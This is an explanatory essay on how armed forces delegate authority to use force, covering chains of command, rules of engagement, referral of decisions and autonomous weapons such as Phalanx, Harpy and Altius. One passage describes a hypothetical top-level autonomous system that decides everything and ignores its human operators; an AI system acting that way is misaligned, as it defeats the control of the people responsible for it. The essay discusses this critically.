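# Would Autonomous Weapons Be Given More Authority Than Human Commanders?

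## Authority, autonomy and the chain of command

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack a target without further action by an operator. Weapons that fit or nearly fit this description have been in service for decades. An armed force that uses one has to decide how much the weapon may do without human approval, much as it decides how much a captain may do without a general's approval. Whether armed forces would ever give the weapon more authority than the captain depends at least as much on how they delegate authority as on what the weapon can do.

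Suppose a unit posts an uncrewed vehicle with a light cannon at a bridge overnight and orders it to fire on enemy armoured vehicles that try to cross. Around midnight the enemy jams the radio link. An hour later the vehicle's cameras pick up a mortar team setting up on the far bank. The software identifies the mortar correctly and the cannon could hit it, but the orders cover only armoured vehicles on the bridge. What is the vehicle allowed to do?

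If a lieutenant and a gun crew were at the same bridge with the same orders, most armies would have a ready procedure. The lieutenant would follow the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when, where, against whom and how they may use force. If those rules did not cover the mortar team, the lieutenant would try to reach someone who could widen them. Whether the autonomous vehicle may fire depends on what someone has permitted it to do and who has the authority to permit more, not on whether it can hit the mortar.

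### From the squad to the head of government

Permission to use force reaches the lieutenant through the chain of command, the line of people who pass orders down and requests up. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in national security, defines it more formally as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective".

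The US Army's chain of command starts with a sergeant, who leads a squad of about nine soldiers. A lieutenant commands a platoon of several squads, a captain a company of several platoons, and a lieutenant colonel a battalion of several companies. Above the battalion, the larger formations of the Army's operational force are the brigade, division, corps and numbered army, according to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

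In an operation, these forces work for a combatant commander, a four-star general or admiral who directs troops from several services at once, such as the head of US Central Command. By law, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commander unless the president directs otherwise, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. Under *10 USC 164*, the combatant commander directs the subordinate forces and sets the chain of command within them. Other countries have different offices at the top, often a prime minister and a defence minister, but their chains of command are much the same.

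Seniority alone does not put an officer in the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may pass orders from the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, but only as a go-between. The Army's chief of staff has no operational command over deployed Army units. A four-star general in Washington may therefore have less authority over what happens at a particular bridge than the captain on the scene.

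A field commander is an officer who leads forces in an operation under orders from above. The term covers both a captain with a company of 150 soldiers and a general with 150,000 across a theatre of war. Their freedom of action differs greatly, but both have limits, since even a combatant commander works under the authority, direction and control of the secretary of defense. A field commander who wants to go beyond those limits has to ask higher command to authorise the action, a request called a referral.

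The White House defines the chain of command as made up of individuals, and a weapon is not an individual, so strictly speaking a machine has no place in the chain. A person in the chain gives the order to use it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons in the US armed forces, requires the people who authorise, direct or operate them to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A machine's "authority" is shorthand for the fact that people in the chain have allowed it to carry out certain attacks without anyone approving each one.

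### Able to attack and allowed to attack

Authority is the right, granted by a superior, to decide on an action without asking anyone else. Capability is what a person or machine is able to do, with or without that right. Hardly anyone confuses the two when talking about officers. For example, nobody thinks a pilot may bomb a city just because the aircraft has enough fuel to reach it. The confusion is common with machines, perhaps because people tend to describe a machine entirely by what it can do.

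A weapon's autonomy depends on how much of an attack it carries out by itself. The steps of an attack, which soldiers call the kill chain, are detecting something, identifying it, tracking it, choosing it as a target, timing the shot and guiding the munition to it. A weapon may perform some of these steps alone and leave the others to a person. The US military eventually built munitions that performed all of them. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes these munitions as having "a degree of self-governance" once a human operator had fired them.

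The Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril, may be able to attack alone without having the authority to do so. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, the drones can recognise and track targets, coordinate their attacks as a group and execute an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as weapons that an operator only supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the drone finds a possible target and the operator must then decide whether to attack or abort. That description may not match how the drones are used in the field.

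Outsiders can rarely tell from a weapon's hardware how much control its operators have kept. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. It said forces there had used the drone to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. The disagreement is partly about what the drone could do and partly about what its users had set it to do, and wreckage is better evidence of the first.

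### The American definition and the loop

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and engaging it means using force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon may also track targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to impact, but its designers intend it to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

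So the dividing line is who picks the target. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the American definitions rest on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and have little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is. A crude device can be autonomous and a very clever one semi-autonomous. (Mines, which go off with no operator anywhere near, would seem to be the oldest example, but the directive leaves them out of its scope.)

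The definition uses the word "can", which refers to capability, while Just Security treats a weapon as fully autonomous if it is both "able and authorized" to select and engage targets alone. The two definitions classify a drone like the Altius differently. The department's practice falls somewhere between them, because it sorts weapons by the modes in which it intends them to function. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode counts as autonomous in review, even if a local commander currently forbids troops to use the autonomous mode.

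What counts as a "specific" group is not always clear. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. The vehicle at the bridge would be autonomous under the American definition, because it has orders to fire on a class of targets, any enemy armoured vehicle that tries to cross. In a harder case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. A person chose the formation but not each separate tank, and the directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one.

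The White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. None had appeared by late September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a Thousand Cuts"), a Russian-language account of Washington Post reporting, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use. A UN group of government experts settled on a similar description in its September 2026 report, also based on whether a weapon can select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator.

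Public debate mostly uses different terms from official policy, based on a "loop" of finding, deciding and attacking. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 directive does not use it either. The "loop" terms are still useful and roughly match the official categories.

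With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. Ukraine's quadcopters worked this way in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact by itself. This roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

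With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, is the usual example. The missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst, so the crew switches the gun to automatic and supervises. The Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised and counts them as a kind of autonomous weapon.

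With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is on its way. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, is arguably the longest-serving case. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, may be a newer one. Ukrainian intelligence has called it an autonomous munition. It can operate where jamming has blocked radio control, and can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets alone.

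A weapon can move between these positions without any change to its software. While the radio worked, someone in the unit could have been watching the vehicle at the bridge, ready to stop it. When the jamming started, there was no longer a human on the loop, although nobody had decided to remove one. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive addressed a version of this problem. Under it, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost contact was not to select and attack targets that no authorised operator had already chosen. The 2023 edition omits that rule, but it does require designers to ensure that a weapon will either break off or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. A weapon that has lost its link cannot obtain that input, so it would have to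 break off.

### Two kinds of escalation, and three ways to have more authority

The word "escalation" causes confusion in this subject because it has two meanings. In an office or a headquarters, escalating a decision means sending it up to somebody more senior (referral). In strategy, escalation means a fight growing in scale or violence (conflict escalation). Referral often works against conflict escalation. For example, a captain may widen a war by shelling a position across a border, and may prevent that by first radioing for permission.

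"More authority" is also ambiguous, and the answer depends on which meaning is used. A machine might be allowed a wider range of actions than a human commander. At the bridge, for example, the vehicle's orders might allow it to fire on the mortar team when the lieutenant's orders would not. The machine might instead have the same range of actions with fewer checks. Both could be allowed to fire on armoured vehicles, but only the lieutenant would have to call the company commander first. Or the machine's permission might last longer without contact. If both lost the radio at midnight, the lieutenant might have to cease fire after an hour unless somebody renewed the order, while the vehicle's permission ran until dawn.

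A weapon can act with little human approval and still have a narrow range of permitted actions. Phalanx faces fewer checks per shot than almost any officer, since nobody approves its individual bursts, but it may only shoot at things flying towards the ship. Harpy has a similarly narrow task and, once launched, operates without human input for the rest of its flight. Whether such a weapon has "more authority" than a captain depends on whether one measures its freedom from approval or its range of permitted actions, so people can disagree about the answer while agreeing on the facts.

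The answer also depends on which human commander the machine is compared with. An autonomous vehicle guarding a bridge does the job of a gun crew and its lieutenant, so it should be compared with them. Software that planned strikes across a whole region would do some of the work of a general and a large staff, whose authority is far wider. A machine could therefore have more authority than a lieutenant but much less than a general.

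Armed forces let human field commanders use force only within limits their superiors set, and they have no reason to give a machine more authority than an officer. They would therefore place similar limits on autonomous weapons, so a machine facing a situation its orders did not cover would have to refer the decision to higher command before acting.

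## How rules of engagement decide when a commander must ask

Written rules of engagement determine which decisions a commander must refer to a superior. Staff officers and military lawyers draft many of these rules before fighting starts. Officers have to ask before they exceed their limits, but less often than one might expect. A captain whose company comes under fire can kill the attackers without consulting anyone, but a four-star general who wants to send propaganda by email may need the secretary of defense's approval.

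### From the Pentagon to a soldier's pocket

American forces start from the standing rules of engagement, an instruction that the secretary of defense approves and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues. The latest edition, CJCSI 3121.01B, dates from 2005. Parts of it are secret, but the copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act includes the main definitions and much of the procedure for changing the rules.

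The standing rules are general because they have to serve both a destroyer in the Pacific and a platoon at a checkpoint. Each combatant commander can add rules for the theatre, and commanders further down can add more for their own missions. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* compares these layers to a Russian nesting doll, in which the permissions and prohibitions on a soldier's pocket card fit inside the rules of the soldier's commander, which fit inside those of the next commander up. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, has written that as many as nine levels of command add detail to the standing rules.

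Commanders at any level may make the rules stricter for their troops, but not looser. American commanders who tighten rules approved by the secretary of defense must report the change to the secretary, presumably because needless restrictions can also make a mission fail.

Rules of engagement differ on whether a commander may take an action they don't mention. Under the American standing rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has restricted or reserved. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a model set of rules that any country can adapt, instead requires commanders to assume that they have no authority for an action the rules leave out, apart from self-defence. A commander who meets an unforeseen situation is therefore more likely to have to ask a superior under the handbook than under the American rules, even if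 superiors trust their commanders equally in both cases.

In a NATO operation, the member states approve the rules of engagement by consensus in the North Atlantic Council. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, an operation plan sets out how to deploy and use a force, but the authority to use it comes from the rules of engagement, and so from political leaders. Each country may still add restrictions for its own troops. American troops under multinational command follow the multinational rules for the mission if the secretary of defense has agreed, but they keep the American rules on self-defence.

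Allies can have very different limits. In Cole and colleagues' sample chart for a naval operation by four countries, only one country lets its crews board a ship that refuses to cooperate, and another lets its crews fire warning shots only with permission from higher authority. Two captains facing the same smuggler could therefore differ on whether they have to ask permission.

Drafting the rules takes both lawyers and operations staff. *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference book for American military lawyers, expects the lawyers to learn what the weapons can do and how staffs plan a mission, and operations officers to learn the legal limits. The finished rules are for everyone who may have to fire. Canada's Department of National Defence (2003) wrote its use-of-force manual for members at all levels who might have to order or use force.

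### Decisions a captain can make alone

Self-defence is the main case in which nobody has to ask for permission. Under the American standing rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack. The right also covers defending other American forces nearby.

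Hostile intent is harder to judge because the other side hasn't fired yet, and no checklist can settle the question. Cole and colleagues advise officers to look for both the capability and the intention to attack. Aiming a weapon, moving within firing range or switching on a targeting radar may all be signs of intention. A ship's captain who is unsure can change course and see whether the other vessel still moves as if to attack.

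The American rules allow people at any level to judge whether an attack is imminent, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. This gives a junior officer a lot of room, but it also means that a generous reading of self-defence can turn into a licence to attack. That worry bears on the title question of *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, in which Corn, a US Army colonel and lawyer, called for recalibrating the standing rules on the use of force.

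Troops acting in self-defence should warn the other side if there is time. They may use enough force to end the threat decisively, but the force should not exceed what that requires in nature, duration or scope. They may pursue attackers only if the attackers keep attacking or threatening to attack. A unit commander may also restrict when individual members fire in self-defence, because the rules treat a soldier's self-defence as part of the unit's.

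Troops also need no case-by-case permission under the standing rules to attack a force that the proper authority has declared hostile. They don't have to wait for a hostile act, so they may shoot at a declared enemy who is asleep in a truck. The declaration takes one decision at a high level and hands thousands of smaller ones to the troops, who then have to judge whether a person belongs to the hostile force and no longer have to judge what the person is about to do. (The passage on who may make the declaration is still secret.)

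Only the president or the secretary of defense may authorise American forces to defend foreign troops or civilians. The rules call this collective self-defence. If a platoon sees a militia attacking an allied village, the lieutenant may have to ask before opening fire, unless the mission's rules already list the villagers among the people to protect. The lieutenant could fire without asking if the militia attacked the platoon.

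### Decisions a superior keeps

Most other decisions depend on what the American rules call supplemental measures, a numbered list of permissions and restrictions for particular missions. Measures 001 to 099 need the secretary of defense's approval. Combatant commanders can approve measures 100 to 199 unless the secretary withholds that authority. Lower-level commanders can use most of the rest unless a superior has reserved the decision.

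The level of command that must approve an action does not depend on how violent the action is. Only the secretary of defense may approve a campaign of stopping and searching ships at sea, because it can interfere with other countries' freedom of navigation. In a sample message in the Department of Defense release, the commander of a joint task force requests permission to use pepper spray against criminals who threaten the force's people and buildings. The commander presumably has plenty of rifles, but the pepper spray request goes to a four-star headquarters because a treaty bans riot control agents as a method of warfare, which makes their use sensitive.

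Cole and colleagues call a rule "retained" when it appears in the written rules but subordinates may use it only after a named senior commander activates it. The commander may do so for one case, or for a set period, area or mission. In the handbook's sample operation, a naval force enforces UN sanctions. Its crews may fire warning shots without asking. The operation's commander retains disabling fire, meaning shots to stop a ship without sinking it, and the commander of the whole multinational force retains the boarding of ships that refuse to cooperate.

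### Asking for wider rules

A commander who needs to do more than the rules allow can send a formal request. NATO and the Sanremo handbook use the same three kinds of message: a request (ROEREQ), an authorisation or refusal (ROEAUTH) and an implementation message (ROEIMP), which passes the result on to the units. Under the handbook, every request must explain why the commander needs the new rule and what will happen if it is refused. Every message must list all the rules in force, so a unit needs to keep only the latest message.

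The handbook's sample exchange continues the sanctions story. Warships from a neighbouring country, Bravo, are harassing the force, and smugglers are using Bravo's territorial waters. The commander on the scene asks for two new rules. One would allow force, including deadly force, against anyone using force to interfere with the mission. The other would allow the commander's ships to enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling.

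The superior approves the first request but refuses the second because the UN secretary-general is about to take diplomatic action. The implementation message then gives the task force the first rule and includes notice of the refusal. The commander on the scene now has the authority to kill people who use force to interfere with the mission, but not to sail a few miles further, although the ships clearly could.

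The American procedure is similar. A subordinate asks the combatant commander, who can approve some measures and must send others through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the secretary of defense. Staffs are supposed to prepare many of these requests early. When they compare plans for an operation, they should identify which decisions normally kept by a higher headquarters each plan would need subordinates to make. A well-prepared commander has therefore made most requests before the battle, and a request during the fighting can be a sign that something unexpected has happened or that the planners missed something.

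### Who approves a particular strike

Rules of engagement define which kinds of attack a force may carry out. Engagement authority is the right to order an attack on a particular target, and the person who holds it is often not the one operating the weapon. A drone crew may have a building in its sights while the officer with engagement authority watches the video in an operations centre hundreds of miles away.

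Under US Africa Command's system, who approves a strike depends on whether it is defensive or deliberate, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Defensive strikes protect American or designated partner forces in imminent danger, and the combatant command typically approves them. Deliberate strikes go through several layers of checks, including a review by military lawyers. Under the Biden administration, those layers reached up to the Joint Staff and the executive branch.

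A deliberate strike may need approval from an even higher commander if it is expected to harm civilians. The American method for estimating that harm, called collateral damage estimation, starts with the target, the weapon and the area the weapon would endanger. If that area contains no homes, hospitals or other civilian sites, the estimate is low. Otherwise, planners look for a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another angle of attack. If people would still be at risk, planners estimate how many would be there at the planned time and how many would probably be killed or injured.

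The rules for an operation may set a threshold for expected civilian casualties, above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior, in some operations the secretary of defense or the president. Thresholds vary by war and army, and Israel's in Gaza have reportedly been very high. In the Sanremo model, a commander may prohibit any attack that would foreseeably cause collateral damage.

The number reflects how much risk a superior is willing to let subordinates accept, not the legal limit. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, even if that harm is below the number. The estimate of harm is also only a forecast, so it can't account for a bus that turns into the street after the missile is launched.

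An air-defence battery may have seconds to deal with an approaching aircraft, and there may be dozens of batteries, so a senior commander sets a weapons control state for all of them in advance. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly.

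Suppose an aircraft approaches without answering the radio, and the crew can't tell whose it is. Under "free" the crew may shoot it down. Under "tight" it may not, and under "hold" it must wait for an order or an attack. The aircraft could be a bomber, but the American standing rules include a reminder to commanders that it could also be in distress, hijacked, carrying a defector or flown by someone who is lost. The senior commander sets the control state for every crew at once, and so decides whether to accept more risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft or of letting a hostile one through. A local commander may impose a tighter state but not a looser one.

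### A mortar beside a clinic

A captain commands an infantry company close to an international border. Four men from an armed group are firing a mortar at the company from a yard beside a clinic with patients inside. The captain's government has already declared the group hostile.

The captain may order the company to fire back at once without asking anyone. The incoming rounds are a hostile act, so this is self-defence, and the captain can see the yard better than anyone further up the chain. A superior may set stricter limits on civilian harm than the law does, but Cole and colleagues explain that these generally don't apply to self-defence. The law of war still applies, so the clinic remains protected, and the captain has to consider the patients when choosing between, say, a sniper and a heavy machine gun. If the captain wants artillery from the battalion or brigade, someone else has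 to release it and check that its path is clear, but the captain doesn't need their permission to fight back.

An hour later, a small drone finds the same four men in the same yard, eating lunch next to the dismantled mortar. The captain can no longer rely on self-defence, because the men are neither attacking nor about to attack. If they started to reassemble the mortar, the captain could reasonably treat that as hostile intent and fire. The men are still lawful targets because they belong to a declared hostile force. In an open field, the captain might well have the authority to attack them.

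The clinic changes who can approve the strike. Suppose the mission's rules let the battalion commander, a lieutenant colonel, approve strikes with no expected civilian casualties, and reserve all others for the division commander, a general. If planners estimate that a small missile would keep the blast inside the yard, the lieutenant colonel can approve it. If they estimate that a wall of the ward would probably collapse, the decision goes to the general, who may refuse. There is now time to ask him, and his staff may know something that the company doesn't, such as that the clinic moved its patients out last week, or that a foreign aid group moved its doctors in. The captain could avoid the question by waiting for the men to finish lunch and walk into open country.

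The men put the mortar in a pickup truck, drive across the border and park in an empty field two kilometres inside the neighbouring country. The nearest house is a long way off, so the collateral damage estimate is zero. This is the easiest of the three shots, but the captain, the lieutenant colonel and the general all lack the authority to order it because their rules don't allow attacks in the neighbouring country. A request for permission would go to the combatant commander and then to the secretary of defense, who would probably consult the president, since the strike would use force on another state's territory and could start a second war.

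If the men started firing from the field, the captain could again shoot back in self-defence, unless the mission's rules said otherwise. But the captain might not be allowed to chase them across the border. Cole and colleagues note that the rules may limit how far troops can pursue an attacker, depending on the military and political situation.

### Why the captain can't simply decide

The captain was just as competent in the third case as in the first, and the target was the same. The cases differed in how urgent the decision was, what consequences it could have, and how much relevant information someone else had.

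The border case is mainly about politics. A government may want restraint in a counter-insurgency among civilians and much greater freedom in a war against another major power. Just Security describes the rules as the way those choices reach troops. In the Sanremo example, the commander at sea may have been right that entering Bravo's waters would stop the smuggling, but the refusal depended on diplomacy at the UN, which the commander had no good way to judge.

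A more practical reason to require permission is that headquarters may have information the unit lacks. The people in front of the clinic know best what is happening in the yard, but headquarters may know that one of the four men is an informer, or that a special forces team is hiding in the next street. It can't always share this with every captain, partly because a captain could be captured. Headquarters also needs to coordinate units. Otherwise, two might attack the same truck, or a battery might fire through airspace that a medical helicopter is about to use.

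No commander can loosen the law of war, so rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but never looser. The model targeting checklist by Cole and colleagues has 11 steps. The first is to check whether the attacker has authority under the rules, and the tenth is to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. A staff with lawyers, maps and half an hour can usually work through the list better than a captain under fire. In the US, military lawyers help to write the rules partly for this reason.

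All of this takes time, and targets escape while officers wait. The standing rules call for clear drafting and proper training so that commanders don't hesitate to use force when they should. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, went much further in a speech to American generals and admirals in autumn 2025, promising to end "stupid rules of engagement" that tie the hands of troops. The Just Security article objects that the rules also give troops permission to kill, and that they serve strategic purposes that a junior officer rarely sees. That description seems right, but it doesn't settle how many officials should have to approve a strike, and the delays that commanders complain about are real.

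### Freedom of method

Armies that keep decisions at higher levels also tell junior officers to think for themselves. The American and British armies, among others, call this mission command, which grew out of the German tradition of *Auftragstaktik*. The superior explains what the subordinate must achieve and why, and lets them decide how. If the situation changes, a good subordinate changes the plan without waiting for new instructions.

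Mission command lets subordinates choose how to carry out a task within the limits on force, so it is compatible with a system in which a task force commander has to ask to use pepper spray. Suppose the battalion commander tells the captain to stop the mortar attacks on a supply road by nightfall. The captain may send patrols, hide snipers, put up smoke or move the convoys to another road, and a battalion commander who believes in mission command won't dictate the choice. But the captain may not shell the pickup truck across the border, even if that would stop the attacks.

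The Sanremo handbook by Cole and colleagues specifies that rules of engagement do not assign missions or give tactical instructions, which belong in operations orders. Commanders judge how to apply force within the approved rules. An officer can therefore have great freedom of method and little authority, or the reverse. For example, a pilot cleared to destroy one bridge at 4:00 with one type of bomb has authority to do great damage but almost no choice in how to do it.

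### Limits that move

The limits on commanders are policy as well as law, so a government can change them quickly. In February 2025, Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order airstrikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News first reported the directive, and Hegseth confirmed it on social media.

The old process could be slow. CBS describes a leaked study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when a strike needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president. Commanders needed two independent forms of intelligence confirming that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and had to expect minimal civilian casualties. The host country also had to agree, and any single objection stopped the operation. The Biden administration had similar policies and typically targeted senior leaders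 of terrorist groups.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reported that, after the change, commanders could carry out strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington. Lamothe's *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say* reported that the administration had lowered the level of approval for many raids as well as airstrikes. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* said that high-ranking officers could strike without White House approval only if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Washington therefore still decided which groups could be targeted, while commanders had more say over whom to strike and when.

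The official said slow responses to fast-moving targets were part of the reason for the new process. A senior defence official told CBS that it could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. It's hard to tell from the public reporting how much authority was transferred. CBS could not establish whether other combatant commands had received the same directive, or whether the requirements on intelligence and civilian casualties were still in force.

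In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Hegseth said that American forces were fighting with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement", as quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*. Rules still existed, because the government changed them in May. During a ceasefire, it gave commanders in the Persian Gulf the authority to hit known Iranian threats before Iran fired, for example if they saw missile launchers moving or crews putting missiles on the rails, officials told Fox News, as relayed in Yeshiva World's *Countdown to Conflict*.

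Mediafax's *Pentagonul schimbă regulile de angajament în Strâmtoarea Ormuz*, a Romanian report based on Axios, gives a narrower version, in which forces could attack targets that posed an immediate threat to ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The ordinary rule on hostile intent probably covered some of this, but not the protection of foreign merchant ships, which under the standing rules requires permission from the president or the secretary of defense. Officials stressed that even with the wider rules, the decision to resume the bombing campaign was still Trump's.

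Limits can also tighten. *Dramatic change in Gaza strike policy* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 the Israeli army began requiring approval from the highest level for every targeted killing in Gaza. Troops could still act against immediate threats. An officer quoted in Ben Kimon's *Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage* (2026) said that seeing a man with a gun was no longer enough to engage without approval.

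The restriction lasted a few weeks. Israel's political leaders and the US-backed Board of Peace had asked for it during talks on disarming Hamas, according to World Israel News' *IDF reverses course on targeted killings in Gaza* (2026). Israeli airstrikes fell sharply while it was in force. When the talks stalled, the head of Southern Command regained authority to approve strikes inside Gaza. The most sensitive strikes still went to the chief of staff for approval, and some of those went to the political leadership.

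## The argument that machines would have to ask as officers do

The captain with the mortar problem could not shell a pickup truck across the border without permission. If an army gave the captain's job to software, the simplest forecast is that the software would need permission too.

The argument for that forecast has four premises:

1. Field commanders have limited authority to use force, and they must ask a superior before going beyond the limit.
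2. The limits exist because some decisions have very high stakes and because superiors often have information that the commander lacks. Both reasons apply to any decision-maker at the commander's level, human or not.
3. Armed forces choose how much authority a machine gets.
4. Armed forces have no stronger reason to trust a machine than to trust an officer.

If all four are true, armed forces would give a machine no more authority than an officer in the same position, and the machine would have to refer the same decisions to higher command.

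This is a forecast of what armed forces will do, so someone who thinks that no machine should ever kill a person could accept every step. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that armed forces give out authority according to trust. Usually they do, but they have other motives too. For example, no soldier dies when a drone is shot down, and a weapon that has lost its radio link can't ask for permission. An army might therefore let a machine do something it would forbid an officer to do, without trusting the machine any more than the officer.

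### Where the argument comes from

Several writers have made parts of this argument while discussing something else. Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, made nearly all of it in a 2017 Effective Altruism Forum post that opposed campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons. Critics often complain that such weapons kill without moral deliberation. Bogosian replied that soldiers mostly do the same. They memorise their rules of engagement, which Bogosian called an algorithm for when they may use deadly force.

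Bogosian's example was an artillery bombardment. An officer in the field, or the officer's observer, requests fire on a set of coordinates. A fire direction centre checks that the shells are unlikely to hit civilians or friendly troops and, if it approves, sends the firing angle to the gun crews, who fire. The army has worked out the permissions and procedures beforehand, and no one person deliberates over the whole process. Bogosian was making a point about morality, but the example is also relevant to authority. An army could replace the observer or the gun crew with a machine and still require the fire direction centre's approval.

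In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) set engineers the fairly modest goal of building a robot that behaves better than soldiers do, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. They suggested programming it to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. Those rules include a list of decisions reserved for superiors, so a robot that obeyed them would have an officer's limits as well as an officer's permissions. They warned that the programming may be harder than it sounds. Human officers, for instance, have no checklist for deciding whether someone has hostile intent. A cautious engineer might leave that judgement out, and the robot would then have less freedom to act than a lieutenant.

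In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, a paper in the Royal Air Force's journal, Wing Commander Guy Edwards defined a truly autonomous system as one that sets its own rules. Engineers often use a ten-level scale of automation, in which the top level is a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. Edwards could not imagine any armed force wanting such a system, because commanders would not want to field systems they can't control.

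That is surely right, but no army wants an officer who ignores all orders either, and armies still give some officers a great deal of authority. Edwards also doubted that a person could approve every shot in very fast fighting, and expected humans to exercise control mainly by setting the system's parameters. A machine that stays within its parameters never has to ask anyone. Edwards's paper is therefore good evidence that armed forces will set limits on machines, but weaker evidence that machines will refer decisions to humans.

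The American Mind's more recent *Machines Under Command* recommends governing autonomous weapons through weapons control status, the "hold", "tight" and "free" settings that air-defence crews already use. Commanders would know the terms, and each setting would be a decision "with a name and an owner". If an army adopted this, a machine under "tight" would have roughly the authority of a missile crew under that setting, assuming it could identify hostile aircraft as reliably.

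### When the machine knows more than headquarters

Superiors keep some decisions because they know things that the captain doesn't, but that may change. AI can already take in a battlefield's worth of information within moments, according to Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) ("The world must wake up to the risks of AI"), a Spanish-language commentary. Software that combined the feeds from every drone and satellite in a region could know more than the general whose permission it was supposed to request. It would then lack one reason that officers have for asking.

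One reply is that the software has this information only because a network delivers it, since the sensors on a vehicle at a bridge cover only the area around the bridge. An army that can combine all its information and send it to a weapon can send it to a general just as easily, and the general may then feel able to delegate fewer decisions. China's leaders seem to want this. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the goal of directing military operations from Beijing as a theme running through the country's military use of AI.

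Other analysts would use the technology to let lower-ranking commanders make more decisions. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends, among other things, that the US military look for uses of AI that exploit mission command. Armed forces could therefore use better information either to centralise authority or to spread it, and their choice will probably depend on their existing habits.

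Headquarters would also deliberately keep some of what it knows out of a weapon. An army that keeps an informer's name from a captain who might be captured has the same reason not to store it in a drone. Edwards cites the reported hijacking of a US surveillance drone, an RQ-170 Sentinel, in December 2011 as a sign of how vulnerable uncrewed aircraft are.

The better reply is that information was never the only reason for the limits. The captain knew more than anyone in Washington about the field across the border and still had to ask, because only a few people have the right to commit the country to using force there. A president may be badly informed and still have that right, and a machine would not gain it however much data it had. The second premise mentions only stakes and information, so it is too narrow. It would be stronger if it also covered who is entitled to decide on behalf of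 the state.

Commanders' authority is also limited because many commanders acting separately can produce a result that none of them intended. RAND researchers have warned that if China's army adopted mission command, its units could become more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis. Each local commander might have a sensible reason for each move. Machines could also produce an unintended result together, however good their local information, which is a reason to limit their authority too.

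The objection does succeed against limits that exist only because people can't keep track of very much. Paul Scharre, a writer on military AI, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because of the limits of human cognition, and that a swarm of drones could be organised quite differently. A swarm could divide targets among its members in a fraction of a second, and asking a battalion to do it would only make the result worse.

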